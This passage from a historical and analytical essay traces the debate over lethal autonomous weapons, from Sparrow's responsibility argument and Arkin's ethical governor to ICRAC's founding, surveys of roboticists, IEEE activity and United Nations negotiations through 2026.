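If none of them can fairly take the blame, the premise fails and it is wrong to use the weapon. Sparrow told Dabringer that the closest comparison he could find was child soldiers, who are the source of their own actions but not fully answerable for them. He expected armies to hold the commander liable for whatever the robot did. That would make someone responsible, but it would risk punishing officers for things they could not have prevented.

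The argument depends on a demanding idea of autonomy. Sparrow distinguished a machine that is autonomous in this sense from a robot that reacts automatically, however sophisticated its computer. He thought the automatic kind was comparable to a landmine, where the blame falls on whoever designed it, laid it or ordered its use. He did not count any military robot of the time as autonomous in the sense that raised the problem. Arkin likewise used "autonomy" in the roboticist's sense, not the philosopher's sense of free will. A robot that only checks its actions against fixed rules is not the machine in Sparrow's example, and a perfect governor would also have stopped the bombing in that example. The argument matters more for machines that learn, because their makers can foresee less of what they will do.

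Asaro raised a more ordinary problem. People could escape blame for killing children because they had relied on a safety mechanism meant to prevent it. A good governor might make this problem worse, since the excuse would sound more reasonable the more often the mechanism worked.

The philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, called Sparrow's argument the most important one against killer robots, but they rejected its premise that responsibility was the crucial moral question and used just war theory itself to defend the weapons. Sparrow's own position also changed. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he accepted that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than critics had acknowledged, but he continued to support a prohibition.

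### What a perfect governor would not solve

If the governor never misidentified anyone and its rules had no gaps, Sharkey's objections about discrimination and exceptions would disappear, and Arkin would win his bet. Dabringer put nearly this case to Asaro, asking whether robots that matched or beat people at discrimination should be allowed to make lethal decisions, and Asaro's short answer was "No."

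Asaro argued that identifying an enemy soldier does not settle whether it is right to kill him. Soldiers retreating just before the other side's certain victory are lawful targets, but most people would think it immoral to kill them. One version of just war theory also requires an enemy to pose an actual threat before killing him is justified, and a soldier facing a robot may threaten only the robot. A governor that perfectly enforced the laws of war would permit both killings. Its programmers could add stricter rules, so this objection applies as much to Arkin's choice of rules as to the machine. But Asaro also doubted that anyone could write a rule for proportionality, because it depends on moral values and strategic understanding that he thought nobody could formalise.

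He rather liked the governor as a device that warns human operators before they make a mistake. In the special section he had proposed studying how operators make lethal decisions, what information they use and how stress affects them, and then designing systems around the results. He observed that a gun that will not fire at innocent people makes its owner less likely to shoot them but does not make the owner more ethical.

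Asaro argued more broadly that good conduct in a war does not make the war just. Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund who had worked on disarmament for 25 years, developed this point into a case for arms control. He shared the worry implicit in Veruggio's 2005 abstract that governments with no soldiers at risk may be more willing to fight. Autonomous systems also create new ways for a war to start by accident, and it could escalate as far as nuclear war. Armed robots could also undermine existing treaties. For example, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited tanks and other vehicles that met its definitions, and a new armed ground robot might fall outside them.

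Even a perfect governor would leave nearly all of this unresolved. It checks whether an attack is lawful but not whether the war should have started, and two fleets of robots that comply with the law could still turn a border incident into a war. Arkin responded briefly to the question of an arms race, telling Dabringer that nations always compete for better weapons, that robots are not weapons of mass destruction, and that international discussion of their use was overdue.

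Altmann conceded that if robots consistently outperformed people in assessing complex situations in war, one could argue that the law and ethics of war would demand replacing human soldiers. He expected robots to take longer than one or two decades to reach that level, and noted that roboticists hoped to beat the human world champions at football only by mid-century. He also thought that such capable machines would bring existential dangers, which might justify banning their development.

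### Sheffield, September 2009

In mid-2009 Sharkey was looking for supporters for a committee on robot arms control. Altmann, Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow founded it in Sheffield that September as ICRAC. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) calls for an urgent international discussion about an arms control regime, and lists five matters for that discussion to consider:

- the potential of these systems to lower the threshold of armed conflict
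- a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people"
- limits on the range and weapons of tele-operated systems, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states
- a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons
- a prohibition on robot space weapons

The founders already held a firm moral view, but they asked governments only for a discussion that would consider a prohibition. This still went well beyond the 2006 EURON Roadmap, which had recommended public debate and greater awareness without raising a ban. Only one of the five points is specifically about autonomy. The others reflect Altmann and Sparrow's shared concern with stability, and apply equally if a human fires every shot. Sparrow's article for the special section had suggested possible limits, including on a weapon's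 range, its munitions and how long it can stay over an area.

ICRAC's founding attracted a good deal of press coverage. Altmann told Dabringer that governments mostly did not respond and that the large community of robotics and AI researchers had mostly not taken up the problem. Conference organisers did invite ICRAC's members to speak, including at events for the military.

### The Berlin workshop, 2010

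ICRAC's first large meeting was a workshop in Berlin from 20 to 22 September 2010. According to *Arms Control for Robots*, a page by the German foundation for peace research (Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung), the organisers planned to invite most of the scholars who had written on the ethics, law or security of unmanned vehicles, along with some military researchers and planners, the Red Cross, politicians and a few non-governmental organisations. Arkin fits that description, but no attendance list has come to light, and it is unclear whether he went.

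A majority of the participants voted for what became the Berlin Statement. ICRAC dates the endorsement to October, although the text also circulated with the date 22 September. The statement calls for an arms control regime that would prohibit armed autonomous robots, robotic space weapons, and nuclear weapons on new kinds of autonomous or tele-operated systems. The regime would also restrict the range, payload and endurance of tele-operated weapons, the number of them that each state may field, and armed uninhabited systems below a minimum size.

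The drafters held that machines should not decide to kill, injure or incapacitate a person, or to start a battle or a war, and that at least one human must be personally responsible for any such decision. They allowed exceptions where automation has long been customary in weapons, or where there is a compelling case that it is needed to protect people from immediate threats. An automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship could plausibly qualify on both grounds. They refused to extend these exceptions to robots that need autonomy to defend themselves or to defeat other robots. They wrote that it would be welcome if the rule made robots less effective against each other.

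The statement records that participants disagreed about the wording and about the underlying ethics, policy and political strategy, and that some could not vote or sign because of their institutions. Twenty-one people endorsed it by name, including all four founders. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen are also on the list, but Arkin is not. Arkin took the idea of "bounded morality" from Wallach and Allen's work on teaching machines right from wrong, so a person could use the idea without accepting his conclusion. Another endorser, Armin Krishnan, had told Dabringer that he saw no serious legal barrier to weapons that select their own targets, a view that gives a person more reason to want a new treaty.

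### A ban or a moratorium

The campaign grew once larger organisations joined it. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations with ICRAC as a founding member, began in 2013. In May 2014 governments held their first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. Sharkey (2014) reported in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that 87 countries took part and that he had debated Arkin there on whether such weapons could comply with the law.

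ICRAC's members strengthened their demands while the discussion was under way. *ICRAC's new mission statement* (Sauer, 2014) gives the text they adopted that July. They now asked for a binding treaty against autonomous weapons that would cover every stage from development to use, "in all circumstances". This wording leaves no obvious room for the exceptions the Berlin drafters had allowed. For remotely controlled systems, the members asked only for talks on limits, regulation and transparency.

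Arkin thought a ban on these weapons premature, but in his 2013 article he supported the call by Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, for a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He added that he was "not averse" to an outright ban if international society saw fit. He objected partly on practical grounds, because weapons with some autonomy already existed and he expected a ban to be about as enforceable as Pope Innocent II's ban on the crossbow in 1139.

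Arkin's moral objection was that a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch had argued that armies have a moral duty to use precision-guided weapons in cities because they kill fewer bystanders. Arkin argued that the same duty would apply to robots if they killed fewer still, and that it made no sense to forbid them before anyone had done the research to find out. The comparison holds only if the robots are more precise, which nobody had shown.

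In the 2015 debate in Communications of the ACM, he specified that the moratorium should last at least until governments had agreed on definitions and researchers had established whether the technology could protect civilians better than soldiers do. If it could not, he would accept a ban. He and ICRAC both wanted to keep these weapons off the battlefield for the time being, but they disagreed about whether the weapons should ever be allowed there if they performed well enough. He also wanted to halt development as well as deployment while calling for a "robust research agenda" on the same machines, but he did not explain where research would end and development begin.

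Arkin also made the case to engineers in an IEEE Spectrum guest post, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, based on excerpts from the 2013 article. The editors stated in a note above the post that the views were the author's own and did not represent positions of the magazine or the IEEE.

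## What roboticists and their societies have said since

Arkin asked other roboticists for their views in 2007, before his book came out and before ICRAC existed. He ran the online opinion survey for his Army project with Lilia Moshkina of his laboratory. Many roboticists have since taken a public stand as individuals, but their professional societies have mostly described the problem without saying what should happen to the weapons.

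### The 2007 survey

Moshkina and Arkin recruited roboticists for *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* through the Robotics and Automation Society's newsletter and magazine and through handouts at ICRA 2007 and two other robotics events. They sought other participants through online groups, talks and press articles, including one in The Economist. They also wrote to 268 legislators from Georgia and Oregon, and 13 answered.

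Of the 517 people who responded, 430 gave answers complete enough to use. Of these, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking. The remaining 116 counted as the general public. The first three groups overlap, and 27% of the roboticists also had military experience.

The survey compared a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including whether to use lethal force. It asked respondents to assume that the robots would follow the same laws of war and code of conduct as soldiers. The first three rows below show how many respondents found it acceptable for each to take human life in war, averaged over four situations such as open warfare on foreign territory. The other rows concern military robots in general.

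| Response | Roboticists | Military | Policymakers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a soldier taking life | 65% | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| Accepted a robot under a soldier's control | 54% | 70% | 71% | 49% |
| Accepted an autonomous robot | 31% | 44% | 45% | 25% |
| Saw saving civilian lives as a significant benefit | 53% | 61% | 62% | 50% |
| Saw risk to civilian lives as a significant concern | 69% | 58% | 74% | 67% |
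| Thought robots would make wars easier to start | 67% | 62% | 61% | 74% |

The roboticists' answers were closer to the public's than to the military's. Fewer than a third accepted an autonomous robot that kills, even on the assumption that it would obey the rules. Arkin's governor was meant to make robots obey those rules, so a working governor would not by itself have persuaded most of the roboticists in his sample. Two thirds also shared Altmann's worry that robots would make it easier to start a war.

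The result was different when Moshkina and Arkin asked about roles such as sentry or prison guard without mentioning the taking of life. On average, 53% of roboticists accepted an autonomous robot, with 88% accepting one for reconnaissance and 31% for crowd control. Someone could therefore quote the survey to show either that most roboticists accepted autonomous military robots or that most did not.

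71% of the roboticists thought the designer would be significantly to blame for an autonomous robot's lethal mistake, compared with 42% if a soldier had been controlling the robot. Sparrow had argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers for a machine that forms its own aims, but most of these roboticists, who might build such a machine, were readier to accept the blame.

The roboticists' answers also differed by where they grew up. When asked whether it was acceptable to use soldiers or robots in the lethal situations, those raised in the United States averaged 2.4 on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), while those raised elsewhere averaged 3.3. About half the roboticists in the sample were raised in the United States, and a different mix would have changed the overall result.

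Moshkina and Arkin warned that their respondents had chosen to take part out of interest and did not represent the wider population. They had more confidence in the figures for roboticists, because nearly all roboticists were online and the advertisements had reached many of them. But the roboticists who chose to answer may still have differed from those who saw the advertisements and did not. Of the 87 people who left the survey incomplete, 43% stopped at the first questions about where soldiers and robots would be acceptable, and the researchers suspected that the subject made them uncomfortable. If so, the survey lost some of the strongest opponents of military robots, and the true level of acceptance was probably lower than the results showed.

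### The 2015 public poll

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank at the University of British Columbia, polled the public through an online questionnaire available in 14 languages. *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) reports the answers of 1,002 people in 54 countries. If their country went to war, 71% would rather it used remotely operated weapons than autonomous ones, and 60% would rather face remotely operated weapons if their country were attacked.

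The pollsters' leading result was that 67% of respondents wanted an international ban on all types of autonomous weapon. They had asked respondents to suppose that "certain types" were to be banned and to say which type they felt most strongly about. Respondents could answer "none", and 14% did. When the pollsters later asked directly whether anyone should develop or use such weapons, 56% said no. This is the better measure of opposition because the question didn't presuppose a ban.

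The sample had the same weakness as Arkin's. Anyone could take part, and 370 of the respondents lived in the United States or Canada. The pollsters acknowledged in Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* that they had not collected representative numbers from all 54 countries, which weakens the headline's claim of a global majority. A later professional survey found a level of opposition close to the 56%. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that Ipsos, a market research company, had questioned people in 26 countries in December 2018 and found 61% opposed to lethal autonomous weapons and 22% in favour. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned the survey.

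People who worked on the poll had links to both the committee and ICRAC. Machiel Van der Loos, one of its two supervisors, had published on roboethics in 2011 with Veruggio and Solis, who both chaired the committee. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society lists that publication among the work of "former and current" co-chairs, but Veruggio's and Solis's names would be enough to explain the entry, so it does not show that Van der Loos was also a co-chair. The poll's translators included Frank Sauer, apparently the ICRAC member who had published that group's new mission statement the year before. The poll's credits do not mention the committee.

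### Letters and a joint proposal

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Righetti, Pham and colleagues (2018) reported in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that more than 3,000 robotics and AI researchers had signed it. In 2017 more than 100 founders of robotics and AI companies urged the UN to act in another letter. The organisers announced both letters at the main international conference on artificial intelligence. Righetti and colleagues thought such efforts came mainly from AI researchers, and wrote that the robotics community as a whole had "largely remained silent".

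Their column appeared in the society's magazine as the first in a series from its Research and Practice Ethics Committee, which is separate from the technical committee that Arkin had helped to found. They argued that letting an algorithm decide to kill would be an affront to human dignity even if the robot acted lawfully. They also feared that once society had allowed this, it would have no principled reason to limit algorithms in policing or healthcare. The second argument is weaker, since societies already set different limits for human soldiers, police officers and doctors. The column called for roboticists to supply technical expertise and help write norms for these weapons, but it was an opinion piece and committed nobody else.

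Arkin found some common ground with supporters of a ban in 2019. That October, IEEE Spectrum published *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, which he wrote with six others, including Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, two AI researchers who had campaigned for a ban. The paper proposed a temporary moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people, with possible exceptions. It also proposed principles for human involvement in the use of force, measures against accidental escalation, and research into how technology could reduce harm to noncombatants. Arkin had asked for both a moratorium and research since 2013. His opponents could agree because a moratorium keeps the weapons out of use for a time, and neither side had to concede what should happen when it ended.

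Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robotics organisations signed an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. Open Robotics, one of the signatories, pledged in Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* not to weaponise mobile robots or support others who did. The pledge does not distinguish between autonomous and tele-operated weapons. It covers the makers' own products, and a company that builds robots for armies has no reason to sign.

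### What the IEEE has published

The IEEE first addressed autonomous weapons through its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which began in 2016. Drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design*, the initiative's ethical guidelines for engineers, included a chapter called "Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems". The finished edition came out in 2019 as a general code. The part on weapons was still under development in November 2021, according to *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems* (Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek, 2021).

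In May 2021, the IEEE Standards Association published a separate report that sorts more than 60 challenges in the development, use and governance of autonomous weapons into ten categories. Miracchi and colleagues describe the categories as a rough sequence: clear technical definitions, then legal obligations that rely on those definitions, then guidelines for designing, testing and operating the weapons. One challenge is that people use the same words for today's advanced drones and for general artificial intelligence. Another is that most governments support "meaningful human control" but nobody has specified what an engineer would have to build to provide it. The report is useful to anyone drafting a ban or a standard, and it does not commit the IEEE to either.

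### The attempt to reach a position

The philosopher Lisa Miracchi, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the roboticist Daniel Koditschek, all at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that a position from the whole discipline would carry more weight than letters from self-appointed groups, however eminent. They planned to hold symposia and form working groups that would draft positions on autonomous weapons. The society's Research and Practice Ethics Committee could then develop these into something for its Executive Committee to endorse. One set of guidelines would address designers, and another would help diplomats with technical questions about the use of the weapons.

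After a symposium on campus in May 2021, they held a full-day workshop at ICRA in Philadelphia on 27 May 2022. *Report on the ICRA'22 Workshop on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, by Koditschek, Titus (Miracchi's later surname) and Hamilton (2022), summarises the talks. Several speakers returned to the old dispute. Christopher Korpela, an Army colonel who ran the robotics centre at West Point, repeated the core of Arkin's case, that a machine can take greater risks to find out who is a combatant. Claire Finkelstein, a law professor, asked how robots could make distinctions that people already find difficult.

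Ruzena Bajcsy, the founder of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory and a member of the society's ethics committee, addressed the question that Wiener's refusal of military money had raised for Arkin. She said that refusing the money was not enough, because defence has funded so much of science throughout its history that even those who decline it are complicit. Her position was close to Arkin's view that roboticists should stay involved, but she concluded that they had a different duty, which was to be frank with their sponsors about what does not work.

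Ryan Gariepy of the robot maker Clearpath Robotics suggested that regulators require weapons to have certain features instead of forbidding others, since a maker can prove that a required feature is present more easily than an inspector can prove that a forbidden one is absent. A ban on autonomy would face this difficulty, because a tele-operated drone might need only new software to choose its own targets, and an inspector looking at the aircraft would see no difference.

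About 200 people registered for the workshop, and roughly 60 attended in person and 15 online. At the end of the day, the organisers asked participants whether they would join continuing groups on its topics. About thirty said yes, around half of them students and a quarter faculty, and most preferred a group focused on robotics research. That was enough volunteers to start drafting a position, but the published account of the questionnaire gives no count of views on a ban or any other policy, so it doesn't show whether they would have agreed on one.

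### The society in 2025 and 2026

No position drafted by those groups has been found. The minutes of the society's governing committee for January, March and May 2025 do not mention one, but they record a change in how the society handles ethics. According to IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *RAS Virtual AdCom Meeting* (2025), Ludovic Righetti, the lead author of the 2018 column, proposed in March to close the society's "dormant" ethics and human rights committee as it stood. The committee had concentrated on workplace ethics, which the IEEE already covered. He wanted a body to promote social responsibility and monitor misuse of robotics. Some members said in the discussion that the new body should educate the community and not adjudicate.

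The governing committee approved the change in May. According to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *RAS AdCom Meeting* (2025), the mission of the renamed Responsible Research and Innovation in Robotics and Automation Committee is to encourage research that prioritises human rights and "peaceful applications", monitor "potential dual-use or misuse", and propose remedies that may include policy advocacy. The mission does not mention weapons or autonomy, but it comes close to the technical committee's founding concern, 21 years earlier, with unintended uses in warfare. The new body can seek decisions more directly because it proposes actions to the people who run the society.

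At the same meeting, the governing committee reaffirmed its commitment to diversity and instructed the society's president to petition the IEEE to uphold that commitment. The society's leaders can therefore take a public stand on a contested issue when enough of them agree. Their silence on autonomous weapons is more likely due to disagreement, or to reluctance to judge colleagues with military funding, than to a lack of authority.

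The society appears not to have adopted a position by late 2026. The best evidence comes from Righetti, who chairs the renamed committee. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) wrote in January that robotics has no specific regulation and little guidance on military or harmful uses of openly published work. They suggested that roboticists begin to define "red lines", uses of robots that the community would treat as off limits. They would probably not have suggested this if the society had already drawn such a line around autonomous weapons.

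Their article is mainly about research that others put to military use. Ukrainian drone makers build attack drones with Betaflight, free flight-control software, and the Islamic State has used commercial drones and open-source software. Arkin had wanted researchers to help manage such uses of their work. Righetti and Boulanin also want researchers to manage what they release, and propose better teaching, rewards for assessing risks, and checks on who can download the most dangerous code. They suggest that conferences and journals might reject work in an "unacceptable" category. They warn that universities, companies or governments could misuse such checks to close off research, and they expect agreement on red lines to be difficult.

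The technical committee has moved away from military robots. In the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Workshop on Ethical Considerations in Robotics and Automation (WECRA)* (2025), the organisers acknowledge that the committee had "not been very active" before Jim Tørresen of the University of Oslo helped to restart it in 2024. The workshop, held in Los Angeles in August 2025, dealt with robots in homes, workplaces and public spaces. Its description covers privacy, safety, cybersecurity, diversity and lost jobs, but not weapons. Robohub's *Reflections from ICRA 2026* (2026) records a robot ethics workshop at ICRA in Vienna in June 2026 with a similar subtitle, "Ethical, Legal and User Perspectives".

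### The dispute at the United Nations

Governments have continued the talks that began in Geneva in 2014 under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Righetti and colleagues counted 22 states in favour of a pre-emptive ban by the end of 2017, while Russia, the United States and Israel considered existing law sufficient. In 2019 the convention's members agreed on high-level principles, but Righetti and Boulanin wrote in 2026 that the members were still widely divided over what to prohibit.

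ICRAC, which had called for a binding treaty since 2014, also made its case at the UN General Assembly's consultations in New York in May 2025. In its *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), Asaro told governments that autonomous weapons were likely to cause "more civilian harm, rather than less", and called the underlying technology dangerously unsuitable. This is the opposite of Arkin's thesis. Both are predictions, and neither man has supported his with a direct comparison of robots and soldiers in combat.

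ICRAC has another argument that does not depend on how well the weapons perform. It holds that the purpose of fighting is to end hostilities and that killing is at most a means to that end. People who design a machine to target human beings make killing the machine's goal and, in ICRAC's word, "pre-authorize" the moral judgement to take a life. Arkin's responsibility advisor relied on this kind of advance approval to make a person responsible. ICRAC considers it wrong in itself to approve a death before anyone has seen the victim. Soldiers also receive orders in advance, but they can still decide not to shoot when the moment comes.

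By March 2026 the convention's group of government experts was working on a draft text, ahead of a review conference due that November. The draft's legal force was still in dispute. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that ICRAC had helped to found, asked governments to turn it into a legally binding instrument in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group.

Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomes the draft's statement that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, which Arkin and ICRAC already agreed on. The principle rules out blaming the machine, but it does not settle Sparrow's question of whether any of the people involved can fairly be blamed.
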